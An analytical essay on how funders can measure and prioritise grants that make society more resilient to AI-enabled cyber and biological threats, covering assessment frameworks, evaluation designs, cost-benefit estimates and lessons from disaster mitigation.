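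Cleaning indoor air takes filters, fans and people to install and maintain them. It reduces ordinary infections, so a school benefits even if no pandemic comes. SecureBio's early-warning system would be far more useful to a city that already had protection such as air filters and masks, because a warning saves few lives if the equipment hasn't arrived.

### Ordinary security first

Cyberattacks by people using AI rose sharply in autumn 2026. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not otherwise new. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

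For a small organisation, this is a strong reason to pay for ordinary protection before advanced AI. It needs to install updates promptly, require a second proof of identity at log-in, limit who can reach sensitive systems, and test its backups. Anthropic gives network defenders much the same advice, because measures such as secure settings and stronger log-ins help even when a patch comes late. Yet projects specifically for log-in security received only about 2% of the early money from the US state and local grant programme, although some combined projects may have included it.

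The agency could describe only the attacks it had seen. More skilled attackers may have gone unnoticed, and good practice can't reliably stop an attack through a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Efforts like Glasswing and formal verification, which work on software that millions of people share, therefore still deserve funding. It makes sense for large companies and specialist teams to do most of this work, since one repair can protect every user who installs it.

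A town choosing between $90,000 for a technician and $90,000 of AI credits should usually hire the technician, who can install updates and fix the backups this month. If OpenAI or another company offers free credits, the town can apply for those too, and the technician will have time to act on what the model finds.

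## Measuring whether society has become more resilient

A technician who installs updates and tests backups probably makes a town safer, but whoever pays the salary still has to find out by how much. Evaluators usually describe a programme as a chain that runs from the money to the harm it prevents. For a hypothetical town, the chain might look like this:

| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | A grant of $90,000 |
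| Activity | The technician installs updates and tests backups |
| Output | 400 updated computers and four backup tests |
| Outcome | The town recovers from a simulated attack in two days, down from ten |
| Impact | Residents lose fewer days of service in real attacks |

Any step between funding and greater resilience can fail. For example, updating 400 computers won't help much if attackers get in through an old server that nobody had listed.

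Funders mostly report inputs, activities and outputs. Grant recipients can count these easily, largely control them, and have the numbers ready when the first report is due. To show an outcome, a recipient needs a measurement from before the grant and some idea of what would have happened without the money, and it risks finding out that the project failed.

The OpenAI Foundation announced the amount of its latest People-First grants, the number of recipients and the 35 states they work in, and described their plans. It also reported that a North Carolina group had helped its partner schools double their revenue from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. But without figures for similar schools that didn't get this help, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the group's work or its use of AI.

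The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review guided by more than 100 experts, found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks. Many of these measures are at an early stage or have not been systematically evaluated.

### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, September 2025) proposes a way to measure how well prepared a whole country is for AI, borrowing from methods that researchers use for natural disasters. Tests of an AI model show what it can do, but the damage it causes also depends on where people use it.

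An assessment starts with a place and a threat, such as cyberattacks on Australia. It then looks at three things:

- **Vulnerability** means background conditions that expose a country to harm, such as heavy reliance on online services.
- **Coping capacity** means what the country can use straight after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine.
- **Adaptive capacity** means policies and other measures that reduce the risk over the medium to long term, such as training more security specialists.

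Adaptive capacity comes closest to resilience in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, although it also includes protective measures that already exist. The framework's categories overlap. Hospital beds, for example, count under vulnerability but also help a country cope. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did nothing, which would be more precise but very hard to measure.

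These capacities depend on resources, which development researchers sort into human capital (such as nurses), physical capital (such as hospitals), and social, financial, natural and political capital. Government policy affects whether these resources protect anyone. For example, a medicine stockpile is useful only if somebody has the authority to release it. The prototype covers only some of these resources.

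The assessors cannot observe a capacity directly, so they choose indicators, which are measurable signs of it. One indicator of the capacity to cope with cyberattacks is how quickly organisations install security updates. The data can come from official statistics, questionnaires for officials, or outside experts. The assessors can combine the results into a score or a label such as "high readiness", but the framework has no fixed rule for doing so.

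### An example from Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. These are some of the cyber results:

| Part | Indicator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Firms with 10 or more staff that had a cyberattack | 30.5% (OECD average 19.5%) |
| Vulnerability | Internet use | 97.1% |
| Coping | Software developers on the site GitHub | 1.8 million, 19th in the world |
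| Adaptive | International cybersecurity index | Top tier |
| Adaptive | Businesses that report taking preventive measures | 70% |
| Adaptive | Government bodies that met required security practices | 15% |

Some of these are weak indicators. The number of GitHub developers stands in for the number of security professionals, but most developers don't specialise in security. Australian firms may report more attacks partly because they are better at noticing them.

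The adaptive indicators contradict each other. Australia is in the top tier of an index that mostly rewards commitments such as laws and strategies, yet few of its government bodies follow the required practices. Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate an overall score, and any such score would depend heavily on the method. In a constructed example that counts the top tier as 100 points and each percentage as that many points, the three adaptive indicators average 62. Giving the government figure double weight lowers the score to 50. An assessor who thinks attackers will look for the weakest point might use only the lowest figure, 15.

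The method also affects how much a grant appears to achieve. If funding raised the share of government bodies that met the standard from 15% to 45%, the simple average would rise by 10 points and the lowest-figure score by 30.

The biological indicators have similar problems. Australia scored 100% for its epidemiology workforce because it had at least one field epidemiologist for every 200,000 people. But only two of six Queensland hospitals surveyed had held chemical or biological training in the past year. The evidence also includes a B-minus that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gave the national response plan based on a comparison with a NATO standard.

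The biggest difficulty was the lack of a baseline. Gandhi and colleagues hadn't defined adequate preparation or collected the same data for other countries, so they couldn't say whether Australia was prepared enough. Many of their sources were rankings, and a country can move up a ranking just because others get worse.

The exercise still identified gaps that a funder could help close, including in medicine stockpiles, screening of orders for dangerous biological material, and government security practices. The framework therefore seems more useful for choosing what to fund than for judging whether the funding worked.

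Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that developers could use the results to set safeguards country by country. This seems risky, because an attacker in a well-protected country can use the same model against a poorly protected country.

### An extension to companies

In August 2026, Simons, Saeri and colleagues adapted the framework to companies that sell or deploy AI agents (*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*). They examined how a company's decisions make society more or less prepared, rather than how prepared society is. They have applied the method to one company, Microsoft, and deliberately gave it no score.

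They used 16 indicators, based mainly on a set of recommended practices from the University of California, Berkeley:

| Part | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 4 | How widely customers use the agents, and how much the agents can do without approval |
| Coping | 4 | Ways to stop an agent, records of its actions, repair of any harm |
| Adaptive | 8 | Public incident reports, outside testing, defensive tools for others |

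Many of these concern the design of the company's own products, so they are closer to capability-modifying interventions than to adaptation. Providing defensive tools to others is a clearer case of adaptation.

The researchers searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. Microsoft's coverage was strongest where safety also helps sell products, such as in security tools and controls on an agent's identity. It was weaker on commitments that could cost the company money, such as emergency shutdowns, compensation for people its agents harm, and firm limits on what it will release.

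The number of passages on a topic was a poor guide to the strength of the commitments. Risk thresholds had the most passages (25), yet Microsoft promises only further review and mitigations for models that reach its critical level, and doesn't rule out releasing them. Fifteen passages covered repairing errors, but "remediation" usually meant fixing a security problem rather than compensating anyone.

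Public documents can't show whether a company does what it promises, or what it does without announcing it. Simons and colleagues haven't tested whether different people would classify the passages the same way, and the categories leave room for judgement. For example, they write that Microsoft's documents don't discuss rapid intervention, but they also list a Microsoft product that detects and stops risky actions by agents. They also don't know whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer or milder incidents. They suggest checking this against incident databases, which would be more useful than adding companies to an untested scale.

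### Why protection is hard to measure

The worst disasters are too rare to provide much data. Suppose a region suffers a catastrophic cyberattack once every 20 years on average, and a new programme halves that risk. The chance of five years without such an attack rises from about 78% to 88%. Five years without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence that the programme worked.

Successful prevention also leaves little evidence. If a criminal gives up because a town's staff checked a strange request, the attempt may never be recorded. Better protection can make the figures look worse, because a hospital that installs monitoring software may discover attacks it would previously have missed.

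The threat can also change during the study. In a hypothetical test, 40% of election offices obey a fake phone call. A year later, after training, 35% do. Over the same year, the callers have started using better AI voices, and the figure among similar offices still waiting for training has risen from 40% to 55%. Compared with those offices, the training reduced failures by 20 percentage points, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the trained offices would show a drop of only five.

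An indicator can also become unreliable once money depends on it. If a funder pays for each software flaw fixed, engineers have a reason to fix many easy ones and leave a dangerous one that would take a month. If a funder rewards a company for mentioning safety practices, the company can add the mentions to its documents without changing its practices. Funders can make indicators harder to game by letting outsiders choose the test and by changing its details each time.

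One sector's resilience can depend on another's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because airline staff couldn't get to work by road or rail. An evaluation of the airports alone would have overestimated how well the city had recovered.

### Designs that still work

One solution is to measure how quickly organisations detect and repair problems. They deal with small attacks and software flaws all the time, so a funder can collect this data without waiting for a disaster. The measure has to include the problems nobody fixes. Otherwise, a town that fixes 60 of 100 flaws in ten days each and ignores the rest could truthfully report an average repair time of ten days. The share of flaws fixed within 30 days, in this case 60%, would be a fairer measure.

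Repeated drills provide data on rarer events. A funder can run them before the grant, soon after it and a year later, to see whether any improvement lasts. Including some organisations that haven't yet received help shows whether a change in results came from the grant or from a difference in how hard the drills were.

A staggered roll-out creates such a comparison group. Suppose a state wants to send a security team to 60 towns but can help only 20 at a time. It can draw lots to decide which towns get help first, second and last, with six months between groups. Just before the second group starts, the state tests all 60 towns and compares the 20 that have had help with the 40 still waiting. Every town eventually gets the team, and the lottery makes it unlikely that the best-run towns all get help first.

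With only 60 towns, this design would detect only fairly large effects. It would also underestimate the effect if the first towns shared what they learned with the others. The comparison ends once every town has had help, so the state has to plan its tests before it starts helping any of them.

A funder that has already chosen its recipients can compare them with unsuccessful applicants. The OpenAI Foundation's first People-First fund and the UK AI Security Institute's research grants each turned down more than nine in ten applicants, so both have a large comparison group. Comparing all recipients with all rejected applicants would be misleading, because the recipients were probably stronger to begin with. It would be fairer to compare only applicants who narrowly succeeded with those who narrowly failed. A funder that has not yet chosen could do better still by drawing lots among applicants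 that reviewers rated about equally.

The People-First fund's budget limits of $500,000 and $10 million are less useful for a comparison, because the fund may have supported few groups near either limit. OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) says the Foundation expected to favour groups with budgets between $1 million and $8 million.

Both programmes would be hard to evaluate in any case, because no single measure suits projects as different as a youth orchestra and a legal aid office. Comparing successful and unsuccessful applicants would work much better for a fund with one aim, such as helping hospitals recover from cyberattacks. The funder should use the application form to ask for permission to collect data, and should pay unsuccessful applicants for their time, since they have little other reason to help.

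### What funders have promised

SecureBio has one of the clearest plans, with its three-day target and promised tests by outside consultants. But its announcement has no target for how rare a virus the system must detect or how many false alarms are acceptable.

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes trying out the company's AI tools in preparedness exercises, with "clear measures of whether readiness improves". The company also plans to measure real-world impact and publish general findings where this wouldn't help an attacker. These are good aims, but the plan doesn't specify the measures, starting values or deadlines.

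Some of the 14 policy projects OpenAI funded have more specific designs. A São Paulo hospital will run a controlled test of an AI system for organising patient information, using artificial or anonymised records. Researchers in Singapore will simulate how households respond to government payments and check the predictions against what happened under earlier policies. Both projects evaluate an AI tool rather than measure whether society is better protected. In another project, the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will link early signs of job disruption to policies prepared in advance, which could help governments respond sooner.

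The OpenAI Foundation has published less about how it will evaluate its grants. Zaremba's essay on the resilience programme explains the four priorities but contains no outcome measures. In Britain, AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) addressed how the institute would monitor and evaluate projects, but the institute has published little about what the projects achieved. Anthropic regularly publishes how many of the flaws it reports have a patch. This is more than most funders do, but it measures an output, since a patch protects people only once they install it.

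None of these funders has announced a staggered roll-out or a comparison with unsuccessful applicants. Both would be easiest to arrange before the next round of grants.

### Measures a funder could require

A funder doesn't need dozens of indicators. A few would be enough for each of these common types of grant:

| Grant | Main measures | Comparison | Protection against gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
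| Detection system | Time from the start of a simulated outbreak to a usable alert; share of test samples detected; false alarms per year | The system before the grant | Outsiders prepare the samples and don't reveal which ones they are |
| Training programme | Share of people who fall for a realistic fake six months later; share who report it | People still waiting for the training | A new scenario each time |
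| Software security | Share of serious flaws fixed within 90 days; share of users running the fixed version | Similar projects that will get help later | Independent experts judge which flaws are serious |

Detection tests need enough samples. If a system catches all 30 samples of one type of virus, it could still be missing nearly 10% of such samples in normal use. If it catches all 300 of 300, the funder can be fairly confident that it misses less than about 1%.

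Officials may start to ignore a system that often raises false alarms. A laboratory that processes 80 samples a week handles about 4,200 a year. If 1% of them triggered a false alarm, officials would get about 42 a year. At 0.1%, they would get about four, which a health authority could investigate.

In a training programme, the share of people who report a fake matters as much as the share who fall for it. One quick report can let an organisation warn everyone else, even if a few people have already clicked.

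A software grant should cover the cost of finding out which version people use. Many open-source projects don't track this, but hospitals and utilities can check their own equipment. The funder could ask a sample of them which version they are running 30 and 90 days after each important fix.

For all three types of grant, the funder and recipient should agree on the measures before the work starts and commit to publishing the overall results, even if they are disappointing.

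## Estimating what a grant is worth

A funder has to choose between applications before anyone can measure results. A rough estimate of the benefit helps:

benefit = yearly probability of the harm × loss if it happens × share of the loss prevented if the project works × chance that it works × additionality × years of useful life

Additionality is the share of the result that would not have happened without the funding. Suppose a foundation is considering a $500,000 grant to help a region's hospitals recover from a major cyberattack.

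| Term | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the attack happens | $500 million | $500 million |
| Yearly probability | 2% | $10 million a year |
| Share of the loss prevented if the project works | 10% | $1 million a year |
| Chance that it works | 50% | $500,000 a year |
| Additionality | 60% | $300,000 a year |
| Years of useful life | 3 | $900,000 |

The estimated benefit is $0.9 million, or 1.8 times the cost.

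### Where the inputs come from

Common harms such as phishing leave records, so banks, insurers and the police can help a funder estimate their yearly probability. For rare disasters, a funder has to rely on forecasts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

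The forecasters didn't expect AI to have those abilities before 2030, but *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that it already had some of them. The experts would therefore probably consider the 0.3% figure too low for a funder to use today.

Subject experts aren't always the best forecasters. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments predicted the results better than biosecurity and virology experts did.

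The loss should include deaths and injuries as well as money, which means putting a dollar value on them. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a case in which AI helps many more science graduates make dangerous viruses and plan attacks. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which the paper values at about $100 billion, or roughly $8.3 million each.

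Drills and comparison groups give the best evidence of what share of the loss a project prevents. Expert opinion is a weaker substitute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts thought that measures including compulsory screening of DNA orders and safeguards in AI models would bring the risk back close to 0.3%. This forecast combines screening, which is adaptation, with model safeguards, which are not, so a funder can't tell from it what a grant for screening alone would achieve.

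A funder can estimate the chance that a project will work from how often similar projects met their targets, if earlier funders have published their failures. How long a project stays useful depends on the type of protection. Tested backups may help for many years, while a detector trained on this year's cloned voices may be out of date within months.

### Uncertainty and speed

If the yearly probability in the hospital example is 6% instead of 2%, the benefit rises to 5.4 times the cost. If the project becomes obsolete after one year instead of three, the benefit falls to 0.6 times the cost, and the foundation would do better to keep its money. Reasonable people could disagree about either the probability or how long the project stays useful.

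Errors in the inputs also multiply. If all six inputs are too high by a factor of 1.5, the true benefit is about 0.16 times the cost. Usually some errors cancel out. If each input is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in a random direction, the estimate is typically off by a factor of about 2.7, giving a range from 0.7 to 4.9. A grant with an estimate of 1.8 may therefore be no better than one with an estimate of 1.3, but it is very unlikely to be better than one with an estimate of 20.

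Speed matters because protection against AI often stops being useful after a while. If the hospital project will be useful only until a fixed date three years from now, every month of delay costs $25,000 in lost benefit. A year's delay would reduce the return from 1.8 to 1.2. But spending four months checking the applicant's plans would still be worthwhile if it raised the project's chance of working from 50% to more than about 56%.

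### What preparing for disasters has returned

Researchers have spent decades estimating the returns from protection against floods, storms and earthquakes. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019) covers 23 years of US federal grants for work such as buying flood-prone houses, building tornado shelters and strengthening buildings. It estimates that $27.4 billion of spending would prevent $157.9 billion in future losses, or about $6 for every $1. Preventing deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress accounts for 43% of the savings.

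Returns vary widely around the average. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) puts the return per dollar spent at $7 for flood grants but $3 for earthquake grants. Adopting the latest building codes returned $11, partly because protection is cheap to include in a new building. Returns also vary by state, from nearly $7 in Kansas to just over $3 in California, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Data Highlight State-by-State Benefits of Federal Natural Disaster Mitigation Grants* (2019).

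GAO's *Disaster Resilience* (2021) gives reasons to treat the $6 figure with caution. The researchers behind it extrapolated from a small sample of projects on high-risk buildings, and the result depends on many assumptions. They counted benefits over 75 years, discounted future savings by 2.2% a year, and did not discount lives and health. FEMA, the US disaster agency, has to use 7%, and reported a return of $1.70 for its own grants in 2019. FEMA's figure may be too low, because applicants can stop listing benefits once they have shown that a project is worth its cost. The Congressional Budget Office, reviewing an earlier study with similar methods, concluded that the true return probably lay between the two.

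The 75-year period makes it hard to apply the $6 figure to AI. At a 2.2% discount rate, preventing $1 of damage every year for 75 years is worth about $37 today, while preventing it for three years is worth less than $3. If the same grants had protected people for only three years, they would have returned less than 50 cents per dollar. Adaptation to AI can still pay off, but only if it is cheaper, protects against a more likely harm or lasts longer than three years.

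Studies of real disasters avoid some of the modelling, but a single disaster may reach only some of the funded projects. GAO describes FEMA's study of Hurricane Harvey, which flooded parts of Texas in 2017. FEMA had spent $205 million to buy or raise more than 1,600 properties in the flooded area, and estimated that this prevented over $330 million of damage. But it had spent about $555 million on such projects across the state, so the damage prevented during Harvey was only about 60 cents per dollar spent. Later storms may add to that figure.

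Florida found a similar pattern after Hurricane Matthew in 2016. Only 40 of the 136 projects in the storm's path prevented damage, and those 40 saved about four times their cost. A funder of cyber defences should expect a few projects to provide most of the benefit and many towns never to face the attack they prepared for. It should therefore judge all its grants together, including those that were never needed.

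Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US counties over several presidential election cycles to see whether those that received more preparedness money later suffered less damage. They estimated that $1 of preparedness spending prevented about $7 of damage in the next election cycle, and about $15 in total, assuming the protection declined by 6% a year.

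The method accounts for lasting differences between counties, but a county may have received money while its risks were changing. The margin of error is also wide, from about $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle alone. And the estimate is an average over past projects, so the next dollar would achieve less if governments had already paid for the most urgent ones.

### Whether voters reward prevention

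Healy and Malhotra also found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. Relief won votes when it reached individuals as direct payments. Politicians seeking re-election may therefore spend too little on disaster prevention, even when it saves far more money.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do care about prevention. In its national surveys, large majorities supported more spending on prevention, preferred it to relief, and kept this view after hearing arguments against it. The samples weren't random, but election results support the same conclusion, since ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

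Both findings could be true. Voters may want prevention but not notice when a politician funds it, since the news rarely covers a flood that was prevented. For adaptation to AI, this is another reason to publish the results of drills. A mayor could get credit for a hospital that recovers from a simulated attack in two days, even if no real attack comes. Foundations can also fund useful work that is too dull to win votes.

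### When protection moves the harm

A levee keeps a river out of one town but can push the water towards another. Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, used house prices to measure both effects for levees the US Army Corps of Engineers had built since 1990. The levees added $862 million to the value of the homes they protected, but higher flood risk took $631 million from the value of homes nearby, offsetting about 73% of the gain. In a later version, Bradt and Aldy (2025) found that protected homes gained 3–4% in value and nearby homes lost 1–5%.

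Most levees with available cost data returned less than they cost. This calculation, which relies on house prices, omits some benefits to the regional economy, but it also omits maintenance costs. About 30% of the projects raised the flood risk in a county other than the one they protected, so local officials could ignore much of the harm.

Aid for climate adaptation has gone wrong in other ways. Eriksen, Schipper and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptation interventions and their effect on vulnerability in developing countries*, reviewed 34 studies of internationally funded projects. Some projects reinforced existing vulnerability, some shifted it to other people, and some created new dangers. The reviewers blame a poor understanding of why people were vulnerable, unequal participation, the relabelling of old development projects as adaptation, and too little thought about what success meant.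 They began with projects they already knew and then searched for more, so the review doesn't show how often projects fail.

Criminals may also switch to another hospital if one becomes hard to attack. If half the harm prevented in the earlier example moved elsewhere, the return would drop from 1.8 to 0.9, and the grant would no longer be worth its cost to society, even though the protected hospitals would still regard it as a success.

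How much harm shifts to other targets depends on what limits the attackers. A gang with enough staff to attack 20 hospitals a month will probably replace any that become too difficult. If AI lets the same gang attack every hospital at once, it has no spare capacity to redirect, so each hospital that resists reduces the total harm. Displacement could therefore become less of a problem as attacks become more automated.

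Funders can also choose measures that are less likely to shift harm from one victim to another. Repairing a flaw in widely used software protects every hospital that installs the fix. Hidden protection can help too, because if criminals can't tell which hospitals have good backups, they have less reason to expect a ransom from any of them.

### Who benefits

An estimate in dollars can favour people who have more to lose. Suppose a fraud-prevention grant could save one company $1.2 million, or save 1,000 pensioners $1,000 each. Helping the company would save more money, but $1,000 may matter much more to a pensioner than to the company. If the pensioners live on half the average income, a funder could count each dollar they save as two, which would raise their benefit to $2 million. The right weight is a moral judgement, so the funder should publish the estimate with and without it.

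Application rules also affect who gets protection. RAND researchers advising FEMA on simplifying its process cite evidence that the agency's mitigation grants pay for more work in wealthier, whiter communities. A study of 27 donors in Malawi, included in the review by Eriksen and colleagues, found that they sent proportionately less adaptation money to the areas with the greatest need. The donors tended to work where they already had projects and access was easy.

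A funder of cyber defences could easily make the same mistake. Towns with good technicians write better applications and are more likely to finish their projects, but those towns may already be fairly safe. If attackers then move on to towns without technicians, the grants could leave the weakest places worse off.

FEMA does some of these calculations itself so that applicants don't have to. For example, it calculated that a tornado shelter in Kansas provides about $14,000 of benefit, so applicants there don't need their own analysis for a shelter that costs less than that. An AI resilience fund could do the same for common projects, such as tested backups for a small hospital.

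### Counting only what the grant adds

If three funders share the cost of a project that prevents $3 million of harm, and each reports the full $3 million as its own benefit, their reports add up to $9 million. They can avoid this by splitting the benefit in proportion to what each paid.

A less obvious error is to add up the separate benefits of projects that protect against the same harm. If backups would halve the damage from an attack and a response team would also halve it, the two together prevent 75% of the damage, not 100%. Whichever project comes second prevents only half as much damage as it would have alone.

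Coefficient Giving says many of the groups it supports want to get only a minority of their money from any one source, such as Good Ventures, the foundation that is Coefficient Giving's main partner. A dollar from a new donor can therefore allow a group to accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. The new donor shouldn't automatically claim credit for both dollars, because Good Ventures might otherwise have spent its dollar on something equally useful.

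Commercial customers might also have bought the protection without the grant. For example, a foundation might give 100 small banks a security tool for three years. If 60 of them would have bought it immediately, 20 a year later, and 20 not at all, the grant adds one year of protection for 20 banks and three years for another 20. That is 80 of the 300 bank-years the foundation paid for, so additionality is about 27%.

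A foundation can estimate how many applicants would have bought a tool without its help by offering the tool to a random half of them and checking how many of the others buy it. Additionality, meaning how much the funding changes what would have happened anyway, will usually be higher for public goods, such as a free database of AI incidents, than for a product that protects only its buyer. With an equity investment, the funder should ask whether other investors would have provided the money on similar terms. If so, the investment may add almost nothing, even if the company does excellent work.

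### Choosing when probabilities are disputed

People who can't agree on a probability may still agree on a grant. They can calculate the break-even probability, the level at which the benefit equals the cost:

$500,000 ÷ ($500 million × 10% × 50% × 60% × 3) ≈ 1.1% a year

A board member who thinks the chance of a major hospital attack is 2% and one who thinks it is 6% should both support the grant. The board needs to resolve a disagreement about the chance only if a member thinks it is below 1.1%.

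SecureBio's $17.2 million grant pays for about a year of work on early warning. If each death is valued at $8.3 million, an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would cause a loss of $830 billion. If the chance of such an epidemic is 0.3% a year, the expected loss is about $2.5 billion a year, and the project would have to prevent about 0.7% of that loss to cover its cost. If the chance is 1.5%, it would have to prevent only 0.14%.

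Those shares are small, but even they may be too much to expect from a one-year demonstration. Its value may depend mostly on what governments build afterwards.

Funders can also look for measures that help in many scenarios. *Building global resilience to AI risks*, by the charity Founders Pledge, gives this breadth as one reason to fund resilience, since nobody knows which threats from AI will prove the most serious. The table compares two hypothetical grants of equal size.

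| Scenario | Return on tested backups | Return on a detector for one kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| That attack becomes common | 2.5 | 8 |
| Attackers use other methods | 2 | 0 |
| Attacks stay as they are today | 1.2 | 0 |

The backups are worth their cost in every scenario. Assuming the last two scenarios are equally likely, the detector is the better choice only if the first scenario has more than about a 23% chance. A funder with a large budget might fund both, but one that can afford only one should probably choose the backups unless it has good evidence about the attack.

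Sometimes a small trial can settle whether a programme is worth funding. Suppose a $5 million programme has a 30% chance of working and would then provide $12 million of benefit. Its expected benefit is $3.6 million, which is less than its cost, so a funder should reject it. But if a $300,000 trial could reliably show whether the programme works, the funder could pay for the full programme only if the trial succeeded. The expected gain would be about $1.8 million after paying for the trial. If the delay reduced the programme's benefit to $10 million, the gain would still be about $1.2 million.

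Trials can also reduce disagreement among forecasters. After seeing Active Site's results and one another's forecasts, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave a much narrower range of estimates for biological risk.

Harm that society can't reverse deserves extra weight. A city can rebuild a computer network after an attack and learn from it, but it can't bring back people who died in an epidemic. If a grant returns 0.8 times its cost before this weighting, a funder would have to multiply the value of the harm prevented by 1.25 to justify the grant. A weight of 1.25 seems reasonable for a severe pandemic. If the grant would need a weight of 100, its justification depends more on the weight than on the project's estimated benefits. The funder should also check that the value it puts on each life doesn't already include the same concern.

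### How funders decide

Funders have published very different rules:

| Funder | Rule |
|---|---|
| FEMA | Benefits at least equal to costs |
| US Army Corps of Engineers | Benefits at least equal to costs, and ideally more than 2.5 times |
| GiveWell | At least 6 times its own benchmark |
| Coefficient Giving, advising other AI safety donors | Typically 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grant |
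| Founders Pledge | Importance, tractability and neglect |

These numbers aren't comparable. The hospital grant, at 1.8, would pass FEMA's test and miss the Corps' target. Without a common benchmark, nobody can say how it would do under GiveWell's rule. In principle, the most useful comparison is with a marginal grant, the last one a funder would still make. If a foundation's other options return three times their cost, spending the money on the hospitals would be a mistake even though the project is worthwhile.

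GiveWell, which recommends charities working mainly on global health, sets its bar for grants at the level where it expects to have enough money to fund everything above it. As its expected income grew, it lowered the bar from 8 times its benchmark to 6, which it thought might allow about $90 million in additional grants in a year. The OpenAI Foundation's income could change much more than GiveWell's, so a fixed bar would suit it badly.

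Coefficient Giving combines estimates of cost-effectiveness with judgements about who should pay. It recommends some grants to other donors because Good Ventures doesn't want to make them, or because a policy group would have more influence with a wider mix of funders. It also admits it was slow to recognise that better AI had made technical safety research more valuable. A funder that repeats its calculations every few months would be less likely to miss such a change.

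Coefficient Giving's 2026 call on health and economic outcomes asked for rigorous, cost-effective work that measurably improves people's lives (Mousa, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, 2026). The call was not for new AI tools (Arizona State University, *Funding Opportunity*, 2026). One suggested topic was how advanced AI should change the way health funders measure cost-effectiveness. In AI governance, Coefficient Giving's staff now spend less of their time reviewing applications and more looking for gaps themselves, according to a copy of its call on Granted AI. That could help it reach places that lack the staff to apply.

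Founders Pledge argues that resilience is a backup if prevention fails, helps against many threats, receives little philanthropic money and is probably easier to achieve than prevention. It has given $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to dangerous AI. Its explanation of the grant includes no estimate of the benefit. The claim that resilience is easier is also questionable, because hospitals and towns have been slow to install protection that already exists.

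Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* recommends one organisation for each of the charity's four priorities: resilience, government capacity, coordination and technical safety research. Dividing the money this way gives some protection against misjudging any one priority, but a very good second project in one area may lose out to a weaker project in another.

A strict rule doesn't guarantee good choices, because the funder or applicant also supplies the inputs. The Army Corps aims for benefits of 2.5 times the cost, yet Bradt and Aldy found that most of the levees they could check had benefits smaller than their costs. They suggest the Corps may systematically overestimate benefits or may approve levees for reasons other than economics. An AI resilience fund could guard against both by publishing the inputs behind each grant, so outsiders can replace the ones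 they doubt and see whether the grant is still worth making.

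## How far adaptation can replace limits on AI

Good estimates can help a funder choose between hospital backups and a virus detector, but they don't settle how far society should rely on adaptation. The alternative is to limit AI itself, by delaying releases, building in safeguards or banning some systems. People disagree widely about the right mix, largely because they expect different things from AI.

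### Resilience first

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. A request for a persuasive email, for example, can look the same whether the email is for marketing or phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor favour strengthening email filters, browsers, staff training and the screening of DNA orders.

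Critics of nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few, argue that falling training costs make it hard to enforce. They also argue that if many services depended on a few permitted models, one flaw could expose them all.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may help, but think they gain a few months at most. They say governments find restrictions tempting because a president can impose them alone, while resilience needs legislation, budgets and cooperation between many agencies. This is a weakness in their own proposal, which depends on governments getting better at routine work they often do badly.

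In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They consider resilience "the most neglected component" of defences against AI risks, although nobody has reliable spending totals to verify this.

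Toner supports briefly delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities but opposes trying to prevent it indefinitely. She thinks export controls on chips could affect who builds the most advanced models, because building them takes hundreds of thousands of chips. The controls couldn't stop someone with eight chips in a basement from running an older model that is already dangerous. Her argument covers only misuse by people. She is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that seize control, and she doubts society would cope with several new threats within a few years.

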